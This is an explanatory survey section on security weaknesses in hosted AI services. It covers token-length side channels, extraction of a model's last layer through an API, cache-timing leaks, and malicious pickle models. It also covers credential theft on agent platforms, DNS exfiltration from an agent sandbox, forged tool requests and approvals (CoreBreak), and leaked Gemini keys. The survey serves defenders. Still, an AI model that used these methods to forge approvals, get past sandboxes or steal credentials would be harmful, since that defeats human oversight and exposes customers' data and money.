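These figures make the fixes look weaker than they usually are, because the fixes worked unusually poorly on GPT-4o mini. For most of the models tested, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. McDonald and Bar Or also judged that padding probably made the known attacks impractical. However, they could still identify some conversations on Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it sent about 18 tokens per message. *NetEcho* (2025), a study of seven common ways of deploying these services, gives one reason grouping tokens can fail: when messages arrive at steady intervals, an observer can estimate how many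 tokens each one contains.

Weiss and colleagues also suggested sending the whole answer at once, which hides the individual token lengths. Chat services avoid this because people don't like to wait. Nobody watches the text appear in the insurer's summarising tool, so the insurer could turn streaming off and lose very little, although an observer would still see the answer's total length.

### What an API reveals about the model

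Providers also have secrets to protect from their customers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of some of OpenAI's production models through the ordinary API for less than $20.

The attack depends on a mismatch in size. A language model finishes its computation with a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is typically in the thousands. The last layer is a grid of numbers, *W*, that turns this list, *g*, into one score for every token in the vocabulary, which is usually far larger:

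*z* = *W* *g*

A toy model might have *h* = 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens. Its last layer might copy the two numbers in *g* to give the first two scores and add them to give the third. If *g* is (2, 1), the scores are (2, 1, 3), and if *g* is (4, −1), they are (4, −1, 3). An outsider who saw many sets of scores would notice that the third is always the sum of the first two, and could conclude that the scores depend on only two independent numbers, so *h* is 2. The outsider could also use these patterns to recover the layer itself, up to a change of coordinates.

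APIs don't normally return full lists of scores. But some returned log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to certain tokens, and accepted a logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the chance of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used these features to extract one layer of a model. According to Zhou and colleagues, Carlini's team estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. One layer is a small part of a model and not enough to run a copy, but the attack showed that an API could leak exact parameters.

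Providers then restricted the features, so customers lost part of a product that had been released before anyone had shown what it revealed. Some had good uses for logit bias, such as forcing a model to answer in a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggested a list of forbidden tokens as a partial replacement. They also considered changing the model itself, either by splitting the last layer in two, which would be inefficient, or by adding small misleading values to make the model look wider than it is.

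Timing can leak a model's design as well. Gu and colleagues used cache timing to work out an unpublished detail of OpenAI's embedding model, which is that it processes each token using only that token and earlier ones. An attacker can also train a cheaper model on a service's answers, but Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that the copy mostly learns the original's style and gains little of its factual accuracy or ability.

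### The cost of separate caches

The simplest defence against cache timing is to give each customer a separate cache. Gu and colleagues recommended this and expected it to lose little of the benefit of caching, because unrelated customers rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. AI agents have weakened that argument. Sun and colleagues examined 17 publicly known prompt beginnings from the coding tools Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each contained more than 1,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions that many users of the tool would send unchanged.

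To estimate the cost, they replayed 5,713 requests with beginnings of this kind, using typical prices. Prompts were 2.29 to 3.14 times as expensive with completely separate caches as with one shared cache. Sharing only the public beginning and separating everything after it added 1.7–2.5%. This design depends on someone correctly marking where the private text starts. If a developer marked the insurer's own instructions as public, other customers could detect them.

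SafeKV, another system, uses software to decide which text is sensitive and shares the rest. Zhou and colleagues report that it blocked more than 94% of timing attacks on average and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as a system with a separate cache for each user. It protects only the text that its detector recognises, and nobody has tested it against attackers who know how the detector works. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) also shares selectively, and argues that defences should take account of prompt length, model size, server load and hardware, which all affect how much an attacker can learn from timing.

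A provider could also delay fast responses so that they look like slow ones. Customers would lose the speed, but the provider would still save computing time. But the delay has to cover more than the first token. *Mirage* (2026), a newer defence, assumes an attacker who times the whole streamed answer.

Some of this work tests attacks in much simpler conditions than a live service. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) simulated attacks in which a cached prompt took 5 milliseconds and an uncached one 50. When Fahey called Fireworks directly from a single account, cached prompts averaged 403 milliseconds and uncached ones 445, a difference of about 9%. A defence that works in the simulation may be stronger than a live service needs, or may not account for noise or leakage that the simulation leaves out.

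### Tracking whose data is on the GPU

Separate caches don't help if a bug in the serving software gives one customer another's data directly. In 2023, a caching bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a more serious version in *Here is a GIFT*, using an old release of vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. After they exploited a known flaw, two users greeted the model at the same time, each giving their own name, and the model greeted both as Alice.

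Serving software is hard to secure partly because it changes so quickly. Shi and colleagues counted about 7,500 changes to vLLM's code in a year, or roughly 20 a day. Their system, GIFT, therefore assumes that the serving software can't be trusted. It encrypts each user's data under a separate key, and the serving software schedules the work without being able to read the data. A small trusted program decrypts the data just before it goes to the GPU, the processor that runs the model, and records which parts of memory belong to which user.

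The trusted program also has to track where data goes during a calculation. Checking every GPU instruction would be far too slow, so Shi and colleagues analysed each GPU program in advance and wrote rules for which outputs depend on which inputs. The trusted program applies these rules alongside the calculation and blocks any step that would mix two users' data. In their tests, GIFT reduced the number of requests a server could handle by up to 5%.

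A stronger version also protects the data from the provider by using confidential computing, the hardware isolation that providers are starting to adopt. It reduced capacity by up to 7%, or 10.7% when the server also used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark with similar results, in which confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs slowed most language model queries by less than 7% and barely slowed larger models.

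Agents add further overhead because each one may need its own protected environment. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, found that a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent took about 18 seconds to start, and that one server could host only about 500 of them. Their system, Omega, puts many agents inside one such machine and uses the processor's privilege levels to keep them apart. They report that it runs as fast as unprotected deployments.

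Neither GIFT nor Omega defends against side channels. Customers who share a prompt cache inside a protected machine might still learn about each other's prompts from the cache's speed. Zhou and colleagues found no study that tested this setup.

### How seldom researchers test defences on real services

Zhou and colleagues' survey covers 120 studies: 52 attacks, 18 measurement studies and 50 defences. Of the 70 attacks and measurement studies, 45 (64.3%) included a production service, but only 15 of the 50 defences (30%) did. There is therefore much better evidence that hosted services leak than that a proposed fix would work on them.

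Part of the difference comes from who has access. Anyone with an account can measure a live service, but only the provider can install a new cache or change how its GPUs handle data. Outsiders can therefore rarely check the overhead or the protection of a published defence at the scale where it would have to work. A low rate of testing on production services doesn't mean that providers use weak defences, since they may test their own without publishing the results.

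For side channels, which include timing between tenants and message sizes on the network, the survey found four attack or measurement studies, three of which showed leaks on production systems. It found one defence, SafeKV, whose developers had tested it only on open-source software. That count is too low because it omits *CacheSolidarity*, which appeared in March 2026, before the survey's searches ended in June. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage of recent work is incomplete. *Mirage*, GIFT and the work of Sun and colleagues came later. The field is growing quickly, and independent researchers have yet to attack most of its newest defences.

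About 44% of the studies deal with whether a model follows its rules, a topic that includes jailbreaks and prompt injection. But none of the 50 defences addresses attacks that run up a customer's bill.

Customers can adopt 20 of the 50 defences without the provider's help, but these don't include any of the hardware or cryptographic protections against the provider. Cryptographic methods would let a model process text that the provider can't read, but they are still far too slow. One of the few tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, took about five minutes per token.

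For some models, customers can check whether a provider has substituted a different one. Zhou and colleagues describe a test that compares an API's answers with those of a reference copy of the same model. When researchers applied it in mid-2024 to 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of the version Meta had released. The weights of Claude and GPT are not published, so a customer who buys either through a reseller can only use the test to compare the service's current answers with an earlier sample and detect changes.

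## Security researchers' tests of live platforms

Security companies test hosted platforms more aggressively than researchers who measure response times. They open an account, upload their own model or agent, and try to reach things the account shouldn't have access to. When they succeed, they can show the credentials or files they obtained, which is strong evidence that a flaw existed on that date.

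### How loading a model can run code

A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers called weights. Python programs often save them with pickle, a built-in module that turns objects into a file and rebuilds them later. A pickle file contains both data and instructions for rebuilding the objects, and Python follows those instructions as it loads the file. Whoever wrote the file can include an instruction to run other code, and that code runs before the program can check whether it has received a genuine model.

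An insurer might download a free model that sorts claim letters by type and deploy it on a hosted platform. If someone has tampered with the file, their code runs when the server loads it, and the model may still sort letters correctly. In a 2024 test, Wiz altered a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, so that it answered ordinary questions normally but ran commands when it received a secret keyword.

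Safetensors, another common format, stores the weights without any executable code. Hugging Face, which hosts models for users to share and try out, supported both formats when Wiz tested it. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and warned about dangerous ones, but still ran them because many of its users depended on the format. A provider that runs such files has to assume that some models are malicious and rely on isolating the machines that load them.

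The software that serves models can have the same weakness. In March 2026 The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that SGLang, a popular open-source program for serving models, loaded pickle data from the network without checking who had sent it. An attacker who could reach the server could run code on it without an account. The flaws affected only servers with certain features turned on, and SGLang's developers hadn't fixed them at the time of the report.

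### Shared machines at Hugging Face

Wiz's altered GPT-2 ran inside a container, which isolates a program from others on the same machine but shares the operating system with them. From there, Wiz could query the machine's metadata service, an internal address that gives a cloud machine information about itself, including temporary credentials. These credentials let Wiz act as the machine within the cluster, the group of computers that ran the models. Wiz could then read secrets that might have given an attacker access to other customers' models.

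Wiz recommended using IMDSv2, a newer version of the metadata service, and limiting how many network hops its replies can travel so that they reach the machine but not a container inside it.

Wiz also tested Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting users' applications. A running application was well isolated, but the process that built it could write to a registry, or store of packaged programs, that also held other customers' applications. An attacker could have replaced those applications with malicious versions. Requiring a login for the registry would have prevented this. Providers therefore have to isolate the machines that build customers' software as carefully as those that run it.

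Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix both problems.

### Vertex AI

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two narrower flaws in Google's platform, then called Vertex AI. According to Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, each exposed a customer's data to someone inside the customer's own project or to a malicious model the customer had deployed.

The first involved custom jobs, in which customers run their own code to train or adjust a model. Google ran these jobs under a service account that could read and write all of the project's storage and read every table in BigQuery. An employee whose only relevant permission was to start a custom job could therefore use one to read all of that data.

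The second flaw let one deployed model copy the others in the same project. Unit 42's malicious model could also copy adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model, even though Google's console didn't let customers export them. If the insurer had fine-tuned a model on claim letters, a thief would have gotten the results of the fine-tuning and possibly traces of the letters. Google fixed both flaws.

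In 2026, Unit 42 reported a flaw in Google's software development kit (SDK), the library developers use to call Vertex AI from their own programs. This flaw was more serious because an attacker could exploit it from outside the victim's organisation. According to Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, the SDK first copied a customer's model to a bucket, a named storage area in Google Cloud. If the customer hadn't chosen a bucket, the SDK built a name from the project's ID and the region. Project IDs are often public and bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker could predict the name and create the bucket first. The SDK checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it copied the customer's model into the attacker's bucket.

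The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model with a malicious pickle file before Google's service read it. Unit 42's automated test did this in about 1.4 seconds. When the customer deployed the model, the attacker's code ran on Google's serving machines and obtained credentials. In the test, these credentials gave access to model files from other deployments in the same hosting area and to the names of the victim's datasets and tables. Customers were safe if they had named their own bucket or had already used the default one in that region.

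Google added a random value to the bucket name on 31 March 2026, 26 days after the report, and began checking the bucket's owner on 15 April. Because the SDK runs on customers' computers, each customer still has to install version 1.148.0 or later. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Unit 42 had seen no attacks using the flaw.

AWS had the same kind of flaw in two products that year. One was in a toolkit that sets up AWS agents and resulted from "unverified ownership", according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) describes a missing check of bucket ownership in a plugin for AWS Security Agent, a service that reviews customers' code for security problems. That flaw might have let an attacker obtain the source code under review and any credentials stored with it.

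### How AgentCore gives agents credentials

Most of the published tests of agent services in 2026 concerned Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for building and running agents. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, by a company that sells software for controlling privileged access, covers four of its parts:

- Runtime runs an agent that the customer has written.
- Harness adds a ready-made loop that sends prompts to a model and carries out the tool calls it requests.
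- Code Interpreter runs code in a sandbox.
- Browser gives an agent a web browser to operate.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore runs agents in small virtual machines, each with its own operating system, which separates customers more firmly than containers do. Customers can attach an IAM role that lets an agent use other AWS services, and AgentCore's Runtime and Harness require one. AgentCore supplies temporary credentials for this role through a metadata service inside the virtual machine. According to AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, it does this in every network mode.

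Any code running in the virtual machine can read the credentials, including code that an attacker has caused the agent to run. The harm an attacker can do depends mostly on what the role can access.

### One chat message and a default role

Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, began with a single agent that anyone could chat with. It got the agent's credentials with one message, using server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request on their behalf. SC Media reported that AgentCore was using IMDSv1, the older metadata service, which answers any plain web request. IMDSv2 requires the caller to get a token and attach it to later requests, which a tool that only fetches web pages normally can't do.

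The risk of the older IMDSv1 was known before AWS launched AgentCore in 2025, since Wiz had recommended IMDSv2 to Hugging Face the year before. Zenity reported the problem in December 2025, and by February 2026 AgentCore used only IMDSv2. This made Zenity's method harder, but it doesn't protect an agent that runs code for strangers. BeyondTrust ran its own code inside the virtual machines and got credentials through IMDSv2's token procedure as well.

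The credentials were valuable because AWS's default role had far more permissions than a single agent needed. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including source code, private conversations and stored API keys. AWS narrowed the role sometime between June and the end of September 2026, but didn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability.

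Unit 42 had told AWS about what appears to be the same weakness on 17 November 2025, a few weeks before Zenity. It examined the role created by the AgentCore starter toolkit, a command-line tool that sets up an agent and the resources it needs. Unit 42 found that the role let one agent read other agents' memories, run code in any Code Interpreter and start any other agent in the account. For example, one rule covered this resource:

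`arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:*:memory/*`

The last asterisk stands for every agent's memory. If the insurer had a public chatbot that answered questions about opening hours and a separate agent that handled medical claims, an attacker who controlled the chatbot could read the claims agent's conversations. A safer rule would replace the asterisk with the ID of the agent's own memory.

The attacker would still need the ID of the claims agent's memory, which was hard to guess. But the role also let agents download packaged software from anywhere in the account. In Unit 42's test, another agent's package contained the ID, so the permissions were more dangerous together than any one of them looked alone.

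AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's automatic roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. The advice is reasonable, but people use a quick-start tool partly to avoid writing permissions themselves, and some will keep the role when an experiment becomes a product.

In June 2026 *AgentCore or AgentSore*, from the security company Mitigant, showed one agent reading a second agent's memory under the same kind of role. A single request returned the staged victim's conversation history, including API credentials. Mitigant warned that these requests look like legitimate activity, which makes the theft harder to detect.

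At its re:Invent 2026 conference, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives each agent its own verifiable identity and credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). This should make it easier to limit each agent's permissions and trace its actions, but someone still has to choose those permissions.

### A sandbox that could still look up names

Code Interpreter has a sandbox mode that customers use to cut code off from the internet. BeyondTrust found that code in this mode could still make DNS queries, the lookups that turn a name such as example.com into a numerical address. These queries can carry data because they eventually reach a server controlled by the domain's owner. If code in the sandbox looked up an address made up of a policyholder's name followed by a thief's domain, the thief's server would receive the name. Replies can carry commands back, so BeyondTrust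 could control the sandbox from outside.

A thief would have to influence the code the sandbox runs, perhaps through instructions hidden in a spreadsheet. The sandbox would also need access to something worth stealing. At the insurer, the sandbox's role might allow it to read every claim file when the analysis needs only one.

The Hacker News reported that AWS launched Code Interpreter in August 2025 and that BeyondTrust contacted AWS the following month about the DNS lookups the tool's sandbox allowed. AWS decided that the lookups were intended. It told customers who need complete isolation to use VPC mode, which runs the sandbox inside their own private network, and to filter lookups with a DNS firewall. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. Unit 42 had also used DNS lookups to get past the sandbox's restrictions.

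Sandbox mode can also reach Amazon S3, which programs normally find by looking up its name. AWS may therefore have had a practical reason to allow some lookups, but that doesn't explain why it had to allow lookups of any name. VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* reports that AWS's documentation now describes "limited external network access" and mentions the lookups. This lets customers make an informed choice, but the sandbox hasn't changed.

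### Tool requests that no model made

An agent normally sends the user's message and a list of tools to the model. To use a tool, the model returns a structured request with the tool's name and inputs, and the agent software carries it out. The insurer's agent might have a tool that pays a claim, with instructions to use it only after the model has compared the claim letter with the policy.

Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi found agent software that accepted requests without checking that the model had made them. They called the pattern CoreBreak and presented it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. At an insurer, someone with permission to message the agent could have submitted a ready-made payment request. The software would have paid the claim without running the model, so instructions and filters that depended on the model wouldn't have applied.

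AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a security bulletin, confirms the flaw in the AgentCore harness. An attacker had to be an authenticated user and could use only the tools configured for that agent, so an agent without tools wasn't at risk. By 31 July 2026, AWS had made the service reject such requests from callers. AWS runs the harness itself, so the fix reached every customer automatically.

The fix didn't cover Strands, AWS's open-source library for building agents, which the researchers say the harness uses. The Hacker News confirmed that on 5 August the Strands code still skipped the model if the latest message contained a tool request. In April, someone had proposed removing this shortcut, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. AWS told the researchers that customers are responsible for protecting the message history, and told developers in a new guide not to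 build it from input that callers can influence.

An application that follows this advice isn't exposed, but AWS's own harness had let callers supply such a message, so ordinary developers could easily make the same mistake. A shortcut that applied only to messages the agent had stored itself would be safer.

Ingber and Ivgi found related problems in two other companies' software:

- Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets developers require a person's approval before an agent uses a sensitive tool. An attacker who could alter the session history could forge that approval. Google's fix, released on 16 July 2026, checks the approval against the tool and details in the original request.
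- Two packages from Vercel, a company that makes tools for web developers, let malicious code already running in a sandbox use tools outside it. Vercel now requires a short-lived, one-time authorisation tied to a request that the model actually made.

The same ADK release also fixed a newer, optional mode that could carry out tool calls written by the user.

### One permission and two attempted fixes

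AgentCore allows some access to credentials by design. The `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` permission lets its holder run commands with full administrator rights inside a Runtime or Harness virtual machine, bypassing the agent, the model and its filters. BeyondTrust showed that someone who had only this permission and knew which agent to target could obtain the credentials for the agent's role.

AWS recommends giving the permission only to people who need to run commands directly, but AWS's own full-access policy includes it, as does any policy that allows every AgentCore action. An organisation-wide policy can deny it to everyone except named administrators. BeyondTrust also recommends leaving Code Interpreter and Browser without a role when they don't need other AWS services, because their virtual machines then have no credentials to steal.

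BeyondTrust found a separate weakness in the AgentCore SDK for Python, in a function that installs software packages in the sandbox. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), a bulletin of 17 June, the function checked package names against an incomplete list of forbidden characters. A crafted name could therefore contain a command, which ran in the sandbox. AWS replaced the list with a stricter rule, but BeyondTrust bypassed that too. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that AWS fixed this second flaw in version 1.18.1 and told customers not to install packages whose names came from a model or an untrusted source.

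An attacker who could influence the package name could run commands in the sandbox. They could get credentials only if the Code Interpreter had a role attached. BeyondTrust noted that the isolation between virtual machines held. As with the Vertex AI SDK, customers had to upgrade to get the fix.

### Agents that administrators thought they had blocked

Amazon Quick, an AWS service for business data and AI agents, lets administrators block staff from using its chat agents. Jason Kao, founder of the security firm Fog Security, found that Quick enforced the block only in its visual interface. *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes his test. After blocking chat agents for a whole account, he signed in as an ordinary user and sent the request "Tell me about mangoes" directly to the API, and the agent answered.

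The flaw didn't expose other companies' data. But Quick creates a default chat agent when a customer activates the service, and neither IAM policies nor organisation-wide policies can restrict access to it, so administrators had only Quick's own permission settings. If the insurer had relied on those settings to comply with a rule against staff using AI, it would have been breaking the rule without knowing it.

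Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reported on 13 July that researchers needed only a single edit permission to compromise one of Google's conversational agents. That agent could then take over every other agent in the same project.

### Timelines and providers' answers

| Flaw | Cause | Reach | Reported to provider | Fixed | Provider's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
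| Hugging Face, shared machines | Hostile models could obtain the machine's identity | Other customers' models | – | 2024 | Worked with Wiz on fixes |
| Vertex AI, jobs and models (ModeLeak) | Service accounts had broad permissions | Data and models in one project | – | – | Fixed both flaws |
| Vertex AI SDK | Predictable bucket name, with no check of the owner | Models uploaded by customers in any organisation | 5 March 2026 | 31 March and 15 April 2026 | Gave it top severity |
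| AgentCore sandbox | Sandbox allowed name lookups | Data that the sandbox's role could read | September 2025 | No change | Intended; use VPC mode |
| AgentCore starter toolkit | Default role covered the whole account | Other agents' code and memory | 17 November 2025 | – | Not for production; added a warning |
| AgentCore credentials and default role (Zenity) | Older metadata service and broad permissions | All agents in one account and region | December 2025 | Metadata service by February 2026; role by the end of September | Not a vulnerability |
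| Amazon Quick | Service enforced the block only in its interface | Chat agents in one account | 4 March 2026 | 12 March 2026 | Severity "none"; sent no notice to customers |
| AgentCore harness (CoreBreak) | Software didn't check that the model had made a tool request | Tools configured for one agent | – | By 31 July 2026 | Published a bulletin; customers needn't act |
| Google ADK (CoreBreak) | Software accepted forged approvals | Tools available to the agent | – | 16 July 2026 | Added checks in version 2.5.0 |
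| AgentCore SDK | Function didn't check package names strictly enough | Sandbox and the role attached to it | – | Version 1.6.1, then 1.18.1 | Upgrade; don't pass untrusted names |
| Google's conversational agents | One edit permission was enough | All agents in one project | Public by 13 July 2026 | – | – |

The severity rating alone doesn't predict how quickly a provider will act. AWS fixed the Amazon Quick flaw in 8 days, though it rated the severity "none". Google took 41 days to finish fixing the Vertex AI SDK flaw, which it had rated at the highest severity. AgentCore's default role kept its broad permissions for at least six months after Zenity's report. AWS may have felt less urgency because customers could write their own role, but those who kept the default had no protection in the meantime.

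These cases also offer some evidence that new features can arrive before the usual controls. AgentCore launched with an older metadata service and a default role that broke the principle of least privilege, although security teams already understood both risks. Cornelißen points out that only the first step of Zenity's attack, getting in with a chat message, was new. The rest followed a pattern cloud teams had known for years.

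### The testers' interests and blind spots

The companies that publish these tests usually sell protection against the problems they find. Unit 42's reports include advertisements for Palo Alto Networks' products. Wiz tested Hugging Face, which then started using Wiz's scanning products. Zenity announced protection for AgentCore in December 2025, the same month it reported the flaw to AWS.

Security researchers have a reason to choose alarming names, such as Unit 42's "Agent God Mode", and to emphasise the worst outcome. Their technical findings are less open to doubt, because providers usually confirm them by changing their software or documentation. AWS and BeyondTrust, for example, agree that the AWS sandbox allowed DNS lookups but disagree about whether it should have. Customers can rely on the facts that both sides accept and judge whether the behaviour matters to them.

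The published tests can't show which provider is safest. AgentCore appears often, but it may attract more testers, and none of the tests here covers Microsoft Foundry. Researchers also have little reason to publish failed attempts. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* has the same limit. It lists four weaknesses that recurred in the agents NVIDIA's testers could exploit during six months of assessments: missing access control, tools that can run any code, unrestricted outgoing network traffic and unprotected secrets. The list helps a customer decide what to check first, but it doesn't show how likely a particular agent is to be vulnerable.

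It is hard to know whether criminals used a flaw before it was fixed. The Hacker News noted that the official notices about CoreBreak didn't address the question. Unit 42 said it had seen no attacks on the Vertex AI SDK, but that covers only what it could observe. AgentCore customers might not be able to find out either. By default, CloudTrail records when an agent or sandbox is created, but not the calls that BeyondTrust used to extract credentials. Even with logging of the extra events turned on, it doesn't record the commands themselves.

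AWS automatically creates a separate log of commands for Runtime and Harness, so an investigator might find evidence there. Customers have to set up an equivalent log for Code Interpreter themselves. For Browser, the available logs don't show what happened inside the session. A customer who finds no trace of an attack on these services may not have had logs that would record one.

AI tools are also making flaws easier to find. Unit 42 used a language model to search the Vertex AI SDK's code and reported that work that once took days now goes much faster. Vercel fixed a related flaw in its approval system in June 2026 and credited Claude and Anthropic's security team with finding it. A rise in published flaws could therefore reflect faster searching rather than less secure platforms.

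## Scans for exposed keys and weak settings

Scans can estimate how many customers a flaw affects, while a test of one platform can only prove that the flaw exists. A scanner searches web pages or apps for text that looks like a credential, and a thorough scan also checks whether each credential still works. In late 2025 Truffle Security, a company that makes scanning software, searched the web for Google API keys and found nearly 3,000 that gave access to Gemini, Google's family of models. Many owners had published their keys on purpose, because Google had told developers for years that these keys weren't secrets.

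### How a map key came to open Gemini

A company that shows a Google map on its website needs an API key. The visitor's browser sends the key to Google to load the map, so anyone can find it in the page's source code. Google designed these keys to identify the project it should bill. Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, uses keys the same way. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Google told developers in Firebase's security checklist that they "can safely embed them in client code".

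Google then let the same keys work for Gemini, which could make a harmless key dangerous, as Leon describes in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. Suppose the insurer created a key in 2022 for a map of its branches. In 2025 a developer turned on the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project to try out a summarising tool, and uploaded some claim letters. From then on, the map key also worked for Gemini, and Google didn't warn the insurer of the change. Anyone who copied the key from the website could read the letters, use up the project's quota or run models at the insurer's expense.

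The insurer could have prevented this by restricting the key. Google offers two kinds of restriction. An application restriction limits where requests may come from, such as the insurer's own website, but Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026) warns that a script can fake a request's origin. An API restriction limits which services the key can call, and would have stopped the map key from working with Gemini. Google's Maps guide told developers to restrict keys before using them in production, but new keys were unrestricted by default, so they worked with every API in the project, including any enabled later.

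Leon, a researcher at Truffle Security, argues that Google caused a privilege escalation and that customers hadn't simply misconfigured their keys. The developer who published the key did nothing unsafe at the time, and the key gained its new powers afterwards. Google could reply that the insurer had ignored the advice to restrict it, which is a fair point about Maps. But Truffle Security also found one of Google's own keys on a Google product's public website. That key had been there since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and could now call Gemini.

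### How Truffle Security counted the keys

Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. PPC Land put the size of that edition at 2.29 billion pages. Google API keys in this format all begin with the same four letters, so a text search can find them easily, but it can't show whether a key is still valid or which services it can call.

The company therefore tested each key by using it to request the list of available Gemini models, which Google returned only if the key worked (Willison, 2026). This request doesn't read the customer's files, and Google confirmed that its rules for security researchers allowed it. The scan found 2,863 working keys, some of which belonged to large financial institutions and security companies.

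The true number of exposed keys was probably higher, because Common Crawl covers only part of the web and doesn't include mobile apps or private code. The scan also missed any key whose owner turned on Gemini later.

The count doesn't translate directly into a number of victims, because one customer can have several keys and the test didn't show whether a project held private files or had been misused. It also couldn't show why a key was on a page. Some owners may have created a key for Gemini and then published it by mistake. According to Abbi Labs, this happens with AI coding tools because the quickest way to add an AI feature is to call Gemini directly from the user's browser, which puts the key in code that every visitor downloads. A warning from Google about old keys wouldn't have helped those customers.

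### Google's response

Leon's account covers the first three months of Google's response, and Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes the later changes:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | Truffle Security reports the problem to Google |
| 25 November 2025 | Google answers that the behaviour is intended |
| 1–2 December 2025 | Truffle Security points to keys on Google's own websites; Google reclassifies the report from "Customer Issue" to "Bug" |
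| 12 December 2025 | Google shares its plan and begins blocking exposed keys from Gemini |
| 25 February 2026 | Truffle Security publishes its findings, with the underlying cause still unfixed |
| 7 May 2026 | Google blocks unrestricted keys that have been idle for a long time |
| 19 June 2026 | The Gemini API stops accepting any unrestricted key |
| September 2026 | Planned date for rejecting all standard keys |

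Google took 210 days from the first report to stop accepting unrestricted keys. It protected the customers on Truffle Security's list sooner, but other customers had to find out for themselves. PPC Land noted that Google's Firebase checklist, updated on 26 February, and its Maps guide, updated a day later, still had no warning about Gemini.

Google is replacing standard keys with authorisation keys. Each authorisation key belongs to a service account, so administrators can control what it may do, and by default it works only with Gemini. Google can also quickly cut off authorisation keys that it finds leaked. The new keys are still bearer tokens, so a thief can use one until someone notices. Requests made with them also don't appear in Google Cloud's usage figures for service accounts, so an administrator who relied on those figures might think that a busy account was idle.

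The June change stopped old map keys from accidentally gaining access to Gemini. It didn't affect standard keys that their owners had explicitly allowed to call Gemini, so anyone who had published such a key still needed to replace it.

It is unclear whether Google met its September deadline. In early September, its guide still described the rejection of all standard keys as a future step. Abbi Labs' guide, updated on 29 November and based on Google's documentation, mentions only the rejection of unrestricted keys. It also suggests restricting an old key if Gemini calls have started to fail, which wouldn't work if Gemini refused every standard key. Google therefore probably missed the deadline, unless Abbi Labs' guide was out of date.

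Some customers found the change hard to manage. Before the June deadline, Google emailed project owners to tell them they had at least one unrestricted key. In *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*, a thread on Google's developer forum, an owner reported checking every project in the organisation without finding the key. AI Studio, Google's website for managing Gemini keys, shows at most 100 keys and leaves out projects that the owner hasn't imported, so a key can be hard to find there. In another thread, *Account restricted to AQ. keys requesting AIza key restoration*, a developer asked for the old kind of key because some tools didn't accept the new format. Google's staff asked which tools.

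### The victims' bills

Several people have described large bills from stolen Gemini keys. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reported a Reddit post about $82,314.44 in charges on 11 and 12 February 2026. The account normally cost $180 a month. Truffle Security later published other customers' messages, and CloudSEK's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Top Android Apps Now Expose Gemini AI* collected three cases from public forums:

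| Victim | Charges | Where the account comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Three-person team in Mexico | $82,314 | Reddit post |
| Developer of an educational app | $15,400 | Public forum |
| Small company in Japan | About $128,000 | Public forum |
| Small business owner in Canada | $10,000 | Email to Truffle Security |
| Developer | $1 million | Message in Truffle Security's chat group |

All these figures come from the victims, and some may have paid less in the end. The dates are also uncertain. CloudSEK, a security company, dates the Mexican case to February 2025, but in February 2026 The Hacker News described the Reddit post as two days old.

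It isn't clear how many of these thefts involved old map keys. The developer of the educational app said an attacker used a map key from years earlier that had gained access to Gemini without any warning. But the Japanese company kept its code private, allowed access only from approved internet addresses, and didn't know how the thief got its key. The bills are therefore better evidence of how much a stolen key can cost than of how often criminals exploited this flaw. When The Hacker News reported the flaw in February, nobody had confirmed any attack that used it.

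Quick action didn't always limit the damage. The educational app's developer received a budget alert at $40 and revoked his keys within ten minutes. But Google's billing figures were about 30 hours behind, and the bill came to $15,400. Most of the charges had probably built up before the alert arrived. At the Japanese company, charges rose from about $44,000 to $128,000 after it paused the API. CloudSEK took this as a sign that Google was slow to cut off access, but late billing figures could explain at least part of the rise.

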